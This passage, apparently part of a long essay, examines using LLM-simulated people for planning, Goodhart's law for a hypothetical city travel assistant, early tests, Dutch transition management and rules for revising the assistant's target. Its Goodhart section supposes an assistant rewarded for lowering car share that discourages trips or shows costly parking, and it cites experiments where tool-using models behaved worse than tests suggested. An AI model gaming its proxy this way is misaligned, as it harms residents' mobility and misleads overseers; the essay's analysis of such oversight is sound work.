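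Long simulations could also accumulate errors. According to *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated changes of opinion matched real ones only when the simulation started from realistic views, and the match got steadily worse as the starting views became less realistic. A year-by-year simulation from 2026 to 2040 would start from real opinions only in its first year. Each later year would start from the simulation's own output, including any errors in it.

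Models may also fill gaps in their knowledge with associations from public writing. *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, which covers 64,000 people in 64 countries, found that models overestimated the effect of education on life satisfaction, perhaps because people often write about education as a sign of success. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that four models greatly overestimated how well demographic identity predicts attitudes. A simulated driver from the outer districts might therefore oppose every parking charge, even though real drivers there disagree about them.

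### A simulated panel for Germany's energy transition

Some researchers use simulated people to choose among futures as well as to predict reactions. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play every member of several panels on Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

Five simulated experts first agreed on 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and gave each factor three possible states. They then scored, from −3 to +3, how much each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another. In a scenario z, which assigns one state to every factor, the support for state l of factor j is

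θ_(j,l)(z) = the sum of C_(i→j)(z_i, l) over all other factors i,

where C is the table of scores and z_i is the state of factor i. The scenario counts as consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support. If fast permits and high public acceptance both favor rapid grid construction, for example, a scenario that combines them with a weak grid will probably fail this test.

Ross and Ross used the scores to simulate 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050, with random disturbances. Gemini then simulated ten stakeholders, including industry, labor unions, consumers and environmental groups. These simulated stakeholders compared four pathways on criteria such as feasibility and equity and settled on one in which Germany makes a decisive shift in 2035, uses little hydrogen and tightens its climate policy only in 2045. Three more simulated experts turned this pathway into carbon prices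 and other numbers for energy models.

Ross and Ross's checks were internal. They tested whether scenarios were consistent and remained consistent when the scores changed at random, and they published more than 250,000 words of transcripts. A reader can trace how the scores led to the result, but this does not show that the scores are right. They report no comparison with a human panel. They also told the stakeholders to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so the choice of such a pathway is not independent support for it. The late tightening of policy was a random event in the simulation, not a recommendation from the panel.

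The simulated experts had instructions to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they also had to reach a consensus on every item. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that simulated groups drift toward consensus where real people would keep disagreeing. Because one model played all the panelists, they could all share the same mistake.

Even a perfectly accurate panel could not consent on behalf of Germans, because consenting means accepting a decision that one could have refused. A simulated union representative has no job to lose, no union appointed it, and no members can vote it out. A correct prediction that workers would accept a plan is a good reason to put the plan to them, but they have not yet accepted it. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that synthetic answers "must not replace human surveys in consequential decisions", because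 they may distort minority views or pass for real evidence. Better models might remove the distortion, but people would still have to be asked for their consent.

Simulated panels could still help people prepare for real ones. The city could rehearse its workshop with simulated residents, discover that the tram and the bike lane need the same street, and bring that conflict to the real workshop. This would fit the supporting role that *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) recommends for AI in policymaking. Ross and Ross's method also lets human experts step in at any stage.

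### When a measure becomes a target

Even an accurate measure can fail once a system starts to optimize it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy may have tracked the goal in the past, but a system that pushes the proxy as far as possible will also find ways to improve it without serving the goal.

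Li and Ji measured a case of this. They chose prompts by how closely the simulated answers matched those of real people who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The prompt with the closest match showed the models example answers from similar people, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on the action outcome rose from 8 to 44 percentage points. The match was a weak proxy to begin with, since across countries its correlation with the accuracy of the estimated effects was only about 0.1.

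In the city, the proxy is the car share. If 200,000 of the 600,000 daily car trips become bus trips, the car share falls to 40%. If poorer residents can no longer afford to drive and cancel 200,000 trips instead, the share falls to 400,000 out of 800,000, or 50%. Cancelling a trip therefore brings half as much apparent progress as replacing it, and may be much easier to cause. A charge on driving can start next month, while a tram line takes years. The city could reach 30% without a single extra bus passenger if residents cancelled about 429,000 car trips:

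(600,000 − 429,000) / (1,000,000 − 429,000) ≈ 0.30.

Some of those trips would have been visits to a doctor or a parent. An assistant rewarded for lowering the car share could discourage people from going out, for instance by always showing them the most expensive parking.

The city's condition that no income group makes fewer trips than in 2026 rules this out, but people can exploit a condition too. If the city counted every bus ride as a separate trip, a nurse who lost her direct bus and had to change twice would add three trips to the count instead of one. Her journey would be worse, yet the number of trips would rise and the car share would fall.

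One precaution is to keep some measures out of training. The city could interview a random sample of residents each year about journeys they wanted to make but did not, and never use the answers as a reward. If the car share improved while more people reported missed journeys, the developers would know the proxy was failing. This check would stop working if anyone kept adjusting the assistant to improve the interview results, because the interviews would then become a target too.

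### Tests that do not have to wait until 2040

The dated conditions of the backcast provide the simplest tests. In the invented figures used earlier, the city's chance of success rises from 64% to 70% if the new services are running by 2032 and falls to 10% if they are not. Meeting the date is therefore only mildly encouraging, but missing it is a strong reason to reconsider the plan.

*From More to Better* (2026), a paper on digital experiments, cites a more formal way to use early results, the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to estimate a long-term effect. If the city has records of how people's bus passes and car sales in one year related to their driving ten years later, it could apply that relationship to the first-year results of a new trial. The estimate is sound only if the trial affects later driving entirely through those early changes and the old relationship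 still holds. The Lucas critique gives a reason to doubt that the relationship will hold when the transport system itself is changing.

Randomized local trials address the critique more directly, because they create a small part of the new situation and show what people do in it. The city could pick ten of 20 similar neighborhoods at random and give them night buses, secure bike parking and the new assistant several years early. Randomizing whole neighborhoods captures how neighbors influence each other, but it makes small effects hard to detect. If the share of trips made by car varies between neighborhoods with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the trial would reliably detect only effects of 6 points or more. Comparing each neighborhood with its own past would make smaller effects easier to detect.

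Residents who know the night bus will end after six months will keep their cars. The city could guarantee the service for ten years in some neighborhoods and one year in others, and the difference would show how much people's response depends on believing the change will last. Even so, a trial in ten neighborhoods cannot show what happens when the whole city drives less and some people start driving again because the roads are emptier.

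A trial could also improve the simulations. Bang and colleagues found that real answers to some questions made models much better at predicting answers to others, and Kolluri and colleagues found the same for conditions within one study. Developers could give a model the results from the first neighborhoods and ask it to predict the rest. No published trial seems to have done this with a travel assistant.

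Those predictions would be most useful if the city published them before the results came in. Before each new service starts, the simulator's developers and the city's planners could each supply a forecast with an 80% interval, alongside one from a simple rule such as "no change". If only ten of the simulator's first 20 intervals contained the result, its intervals would almost certainly be too narrow. Assuming the errors were independent, a forecaster with accurate 80% intervals would do that badly only about once in 400 times. Publishing the forecasts in advance would also make it harder to redefine success afterward.

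A good forecasting record can still be misleading if most of the forecasts concerned small fare changes, because the simulator might score well for years and then fail when the tram opened. The city should therefore keep a separate score for changes unlike anything in the simulator's data, although few such changes will happen before 2040.

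## How can a long course be steered and the target revised?

Suppose in 2032 the night buses are late and the car share is still 58%. The city could change the travel assistant, the transport measures or the target, and it needs rules for deciding which. Dutch researchers and officials faced a similar problem around 2000, while planning changes in energy, transport and farming that would take a generation. They developed transition management, which governs long social change through shared visions, small experiments and repeated revision. In *More evolution than revolution*, Rotmans, Kemp and van Asselt (2001) left the choice of goals to society but wanted governments to pursue them step by step and adjust them regularly.

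### Niches, regimes and landscapes

The method builds on a three-level model of how societies change their technology. *CAUTION! Transitions ahead* (Shove and Walker, 2007) outlines the model and then criticizes its use. The regime is the dominant arrangement, which in the hypothetical city consists of cars and the roads, parking rules, repair shops and habits that go with them. A niche is a partly protected space where people can try an alternative before it can compete, such as a neighborhood with a guaranteed night bus. The landscape is the slowly changing background, including the age of the population and common ideas about a good life. An alternative tends to spread if it is ready when the regime comes under pressure. The night bus might spread if fuel became expensive soon after the bus became reliable.

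Nobody controls all three levels, so transition managers try to influence changes that are already under way. *Dutch Policies to Manage the Transition to Sustainable Energy* (Kemp and Loorbach, 2005) describes a repeating four-part cycle. Organizers first set up a transition arena, a network of people who analyze the problem and develop long-term visions. The arena starts outside everyday politics but needs the support of a minister or someone else with power. Its members then work out possible routes and an agenda, and form coalitions to run experiments. Finally, they evaluate the results, revise the visions and begin again. *Transition management for sustainable development* (Loorbach, 2010) similarly distinguishes four types of governance activity: strategic, tactical, operational and reflexive.

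The cycle includes backcasting, but participants expect to change the vision as they learn. They also judge each policy by its contribution both to current goals and to the whole transition. A trial night bus that carries few passengers fails by the first standard. It could still succeed by the second if the city learned from the trial that people were avoiding unlit stops, because it could then fix the lighting before buying 50 more buses.

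### Several visions instead of a blueprint

Transition managers prefer several provisional visions because nobody knows in advance which technologies will work or what side effects they will have. A government that commits to one solution may build infrastructure that makes it hard to switch later. Rotmans and Loorbach's *Complexity and Transition Management* bases the approach partly on variation and selection, ideas from the study of complex systems. People try different options, keep the promising ones and use the results to improve their visions.

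If three routes to a goal each have an independent 50% chance of working, trying all three gives a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance that at least one works. This assumes that there is enough money to try all three properly and that they do not share a weakness. For example, three kinds of bus service would all fail if the city could not hire drivers.

Open visions also attract more participants. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs said in 2004 that it preferred "ambitions" to targets because companies and other groups could then join for their own reasons. Kemp and Loorbach think ministries accepted transition management partly because it did not threaten their existing policies, and because skeptics found it hard to argue against innovation and learning. Some environmental groups suspected that the government was using distant visions to avoid its present responsibilities.

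A firm goal can work well when the solution is known. After a huge gas field was discovered in the Netherlands in 1959, the Dutch government set clear objectives for replacing coal with natural gas in homes, and the change was complete by the end of the 1960s. The city also has a firm target but does not know which combination of services will achieve it, so it can keep the target and try several competing routes.

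### The Dutch energy transition

The main test of transition management began with the Dutch energy system. The Ministry of Economic Affairs described four possible worlds in 2050, which differed in how international they were and how far ahead people planned. Options that fitted all four worlds became the program's main routes: cleaner gas, more efficient production chains, biomass, alternative motor fuels and sustainable electricity. Companies, researchers, officials and nonprofit groups agreed to aim for biomass to provide 20–40% of the primary energy supply by 2050.

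The arenas were platforms, each with 10 to 15 members from business, government, research and civil society. A chair chose the members for their knowledge and ideas, not to represent particular groups. By 2008 there were seven platforms and 31 official routes, ranging from small household power units to greenhouses that produce energy. In 2006, a task force chaired by the head of Shell Netherlands presented the overall plan, which included halving carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

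The government directed money to the official routes. According to Kemp and Loorbach, the ministry's budget for transition policy rose from about €200,000 in 2000 to about €80 million for 2005, although some of this was relabelled research money. One fund offered €35 million for experiments. To qualify, an experiment had to belong to an official route, give outside groups an important role and set explicit learning goals for every partner. Between 2004 and 2007, the government spent about €160 million on experiments and demonstration projects.

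The program was good at bringing people together. The number of participants grew from around ten in 2000 to several hundred by the end of 2004, and they formed more than 75 coalitions. Makers of bioplastics, for example, created an association that talked to the government on their behalf, and almost all municipalities came to accept bioplastics in compost, which no single company had managed to achieve.

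The energy system changed much less. Renewable sources supplied 2.6% of the energy the Netherlands used in 2006 and 3.8% in 2010, while the European Union average rose from 9.0% to 12.4%. These figures show that a country can run an active program of visions and experiments while its energy supply changes slowly. They do not isolate the program's effect, because subsidies, taxes and other policies also mattered and some of the experiments needed decades to produce results.

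Kern and Smith (2008), in *Restructuring energy systems for sustainability?*, found considerable achievements but warned that the existing energy industry could capture the program and undermine its aim of restructuring the system. The earliest choices support this concern. Participants left solar and wind power out of the first phase because they considered neither innovative enough, but both later grew enormously worldwide. Having several visions did not prevent this mistake, because the same group decided which options to include in them.

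The more favorable early accounts deserve some caution, because the people who knew the program best also had a stake in its success. Kemp helped design transition management, and Loorbach took part in several of its projects. Kemp and Rotmans (2009) describe the approach as something researchers and policymakers produced together.

### Who does the steering?

Shove and Walker object that transition management can hide political choices behind technical vocabulary. Someone has to decide what counts as the system, what is wrong with it and which direction is better. Naming "sustainability" as the goal does not settle these questions, since people disagree about whether it includes nuclear power, for example. A manager who claims to steer the system from outside is part of it and has only a partial view. Public participation does not remove the problem, because organizers can use a workshop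 to co-opt opponents instead of answering their objections.

Hendriks (2009), in *Policy design without democracy?*, studied how people in the Dutch program understood its democratic basis. Their dominant account relied on elites and experts, and put knowledge ahead of democratic concerns. Other participants appealed to elected government or to bargaining among interest groups. Hendriks also pointed out that democracy can help long-term policy by giving it public legitimacy and making someone accountable for it, despite the common complaint that elections make governments shortsighted.

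Rotmans and Kemp (2008) reply in *Detour Ahead* that transition management doesn't impose one solution but explores many options in repeated rounds and selects among them as people learn. This is a good answer to the charge that managers claim to know the destination in advance, but a weaker one to the question of power, because whoever picks the experiments and judges their results can still shape the outcome. In Kemp and Loorbach's account, final authorization comes from the ordinary political process, but a parliament has less to decide if it sees only the options that survived earlier rounds.

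The article *What about the politics?* predicts that long-term energy transitions will be messy and full of conflict. This is a reason for the city to have its disputes in the council, where residents can see them. The tram company and the taxi drivers can give evidence to an arena, but neither should decide which routes the assistant may recommend.

Shove and Walker also complain that managers watch the changes they want and miss the others. Their example is air conditioning, which spread to countries that had managed without it and changed what people there considered comfortable. In the city, self-driving taxis could spread in the same way while everyone was measuring bus use. Still, Shove and Walker do not want people to stop trying to steer. They accept that believing in one's own influence can be useful even when it is partly an illusion, because it leads people to act and to repair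 what goes wrong.

### Rules for revising the assistant's target

Shove and Walker ask who will revise the goals, what they will monitor and how often. The rules below are proposed answers for the travel assistant. No published project seems to have applied transition management to training a model. The closest precedent is OpenAI's public consultation on its Model Spec, which covers a model's conduct rather than a social goal.

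| What may change | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| The 30% target and its date | The council, after a public process | After the milestones of 2028, 2032 and 2036 |
| Definitions, such as what counts as a car trip | The council | At the same reviews, or earlier if a new service exceeds 2% of trips |
| The assistant's instructions, such as the 20-minute limit | A council committee that meets in public | Once a year, or sooner if residents are being harmed |
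| The model's parameters | The developers | Whenever a new version passes a fixed set of tests |

The rules separate these decisions because they need different evidence. If the city misses a milestone, the council should first look at the measures. Late buses are a reason to hire drivers or find another way to reach the target, but they do not show that residents have stopped wanting fewer cars. The council would have better reason to reconsider the target if people in the trial neighborhoods disliked living with fewer cars, or if the yearly interviews showed that poorer residents were giving up trips.

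A newly elected council could also reopen the target, since voters may have chosen it to do that. A petition with enough signatures could force a review. The developers could report problems but not start a review on their own. The assistant's conversations with residents should not count as votes.

Opinion polls are a poor trigger for reopening the target. If 52% of residents supported the target and this never changed, a poll of 1,000 people would still show support below 50% about one time in ten, because its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the city polled every month and reopened the target after any result below 50%, it would have a 73% chance of reopening it at least once in a given year. Residents would have little reason to sell a car if the plan might change every few months.

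Retraining needs a different safeguard, because it can move the assistant away from the target without a vote. The developers will want to add new trip logs to teach the assistant about closed roads and new services. But the logs also contain people's driving habits, and the experiments on elasticity showed that further training can bring back a model's older behavior. Before each release, the developers should give the old and new versions the same 5,000 travel requests, with identical services, prices and instructions. If the old version suggests a car for 30% of them and the new one for 36%, retraining has moved the assistant away from the target. The developers should then reject the new version or train it again with more examples of the chosen advice.

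The city can try competing versions in niches before everyone uses them. One version might favor cycling, and another might combine buses with shared taxis. A third could come from a group outside the program, such as an association of disabled residents, so that the arena does not choose every option. The city would start each trial by writing down what it hopes to learn, as under the Dutch funding rules.

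The city should test the winning version again with new users before adopting it, because its lead may be due to chance. With the figures used earlier, the average car share among 10,000 users has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the best result among ten equally good versions will look about 0.46 points better than average by chance. The city should also keep one or two of the other versions running, because a version that does badly in 2027 may do well after the trams open, just as solar power became more attractive once it was cheaper.

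### Can scheduled revision keep up?

*The Specification Trap* presents an objection to any such schedule. It argues that a fixed target is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring, but insufficient on its own for an autonomous system whose abilities keep growing and whose actions change the world around it.

As described earlier, records of people's choices do not settle what they ought to choose. The argument adds two more problems. First, values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale, in which case any fixed weighting of them is arbitrary. Second, a widely used AI system can change the meaning of the words in its own specification. For example, developers might require an assistant to get a user's consent before it acts. If users grow emotionally attached to it, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant then has their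 consent in the original sense, but the requirement no longer protects them.

The usual remedies interfere with one another. Developers can avoid a fixed weighting by keeping several objectives separate, but this does not help if the objectives change meaning. They can collect newer data, but people will have expressed their preferences in the old terms. *The Specification Trap* identifies the danger as closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs. Regular retraining only "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system pursues a fixed target between updates. Continuously changing the parameters does not help either if the objective and the concepts stay the same.

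Self-driving minibuses show how this could happen to the city. Suppose they arrive in 2031, and the council defines a car as any vehicle with fewer than nine seats. The assistant would discourage people from sharing a six-seat minibus, although sharing might make the streets quieter. If the council had instead defined a car as a vehicle driven by one of its occupants, the city could meet its target with streets full of driverless taxis, many of them empty. Counting car trips more accurately would not solve either problem.

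The objection is that ordinary updates replace the content of a specification but keep its concepts. Scheduled revision can answer much of this if the reviews cover definitions as well as numbers. A council can replace a concept, as legislatures do when they amend the definitions in a law. Its vote also settles questions that more data about behavior could not. The council still has to weigh speed against quiet without a common scale, but residents can challenge its choice and a later council can reverse it.

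The time between reviews remains a weakness. On a four-year schedule, the target is two years old on average and sometimes nearly four, so the proposed rules allow an early review when a new service spreads. This delay is probably tolerable for an assistant that gives travel advice, but less so for an autonomous system that sets parking prices, signs contracts with taxi companies and reroutes buses, because it could transform the city before the council met again. The council could limit how much the system may change the city between reviews, for instance by capping price increases and banning contracts that run past the next review.

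*The Specification Trap* recommends a more radical solution, a system whose values form and change through continuous interaction with people. It gives no working example and leaves open whether such a system is possible. It acknowledges that the system's values could drift, that someone could manipulate them, and that the rules for overseeing it could become closed. Continuous revision has another drawback for a public target. Residents can hold the council responsible for a 30% target because it stays the same long enough for them to compare it with the results, which they could not do if the assistant adjusted its aims after every conversation.

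The evidence for the paper's broader claim is also indirect. The paper cites experiments in which models with tools and more independence behaved worse than ordinary tests had suggested. Those experiments did not compare fixed targets with revisable ones, so they do not show that fixed targets caused the bad behavior.

### Drifting back to present habits

Revision can also destroy a target gradually. Let s be the car share and T the target, and suppose that between reviews the city closes a fraction a of the gap between them. At each review, the council raises the target by a fraction b of the same gap to make it more "realistic". If this continues, the car share and the target meet at

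T_final = T_0 + (s_0 − T_0) × b / (a + b).

If the starting share is 60%, the target is 30%, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the first review raises the target by only 3 points, to 33%, which might seem reasonable. Eventually the target reaches 40%, and the city can announce success despite missing the original target by 10 points. If a and b are equal, so that the council raises the target at each review by as much as the city lowers the share, the share and the target meet at 45%.

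Several pressures push in this direction. Shove and Walker point out that the systems people live in today always shape their visions of the future. A resident who has never had a reliable night bus will find it hard to imagine relying on one. Companies that profit from the present arrangement can afford to send someone to every review. Soft goals carry another risk. Kemp and Loorbach describe the Dutch biomass ambitions as soft goals that would change over time and that nobody would use for strict political evaluation. Participants could adapt such goals easily, but voters would find it hard to tell whether the program had failed.

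The city could make drift harder by publishing the original target at every review, along with each later change and the reasons for it. Councilors who proposed going from 36% to 39% would then have to defend the full 9-point increase from the original 30% as well as the latest 3 points. Reviewers could also give extra weight to evidence from people who had lived with the new services for several years. And the council could refuse to count current driving as a reason for a weaker target, because the city already knew the car share was 60% when it chose 30%.

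Making the target too hard to change would create the opposite danger, value lock-in. If weakening the target required a two-thirds vote, the voters of 2026 could overrule a majority in 2036. It would be better to let an ordinary majority change the target in either direction. If residents come to believe the assistant is harming them, the council should be able to remove the target from the assistant's instructions that same day, but a decision to aim for 40% instead can wait for the next review, when residents of the trial neighborhoods can tell the council how living with fewer cars has been.
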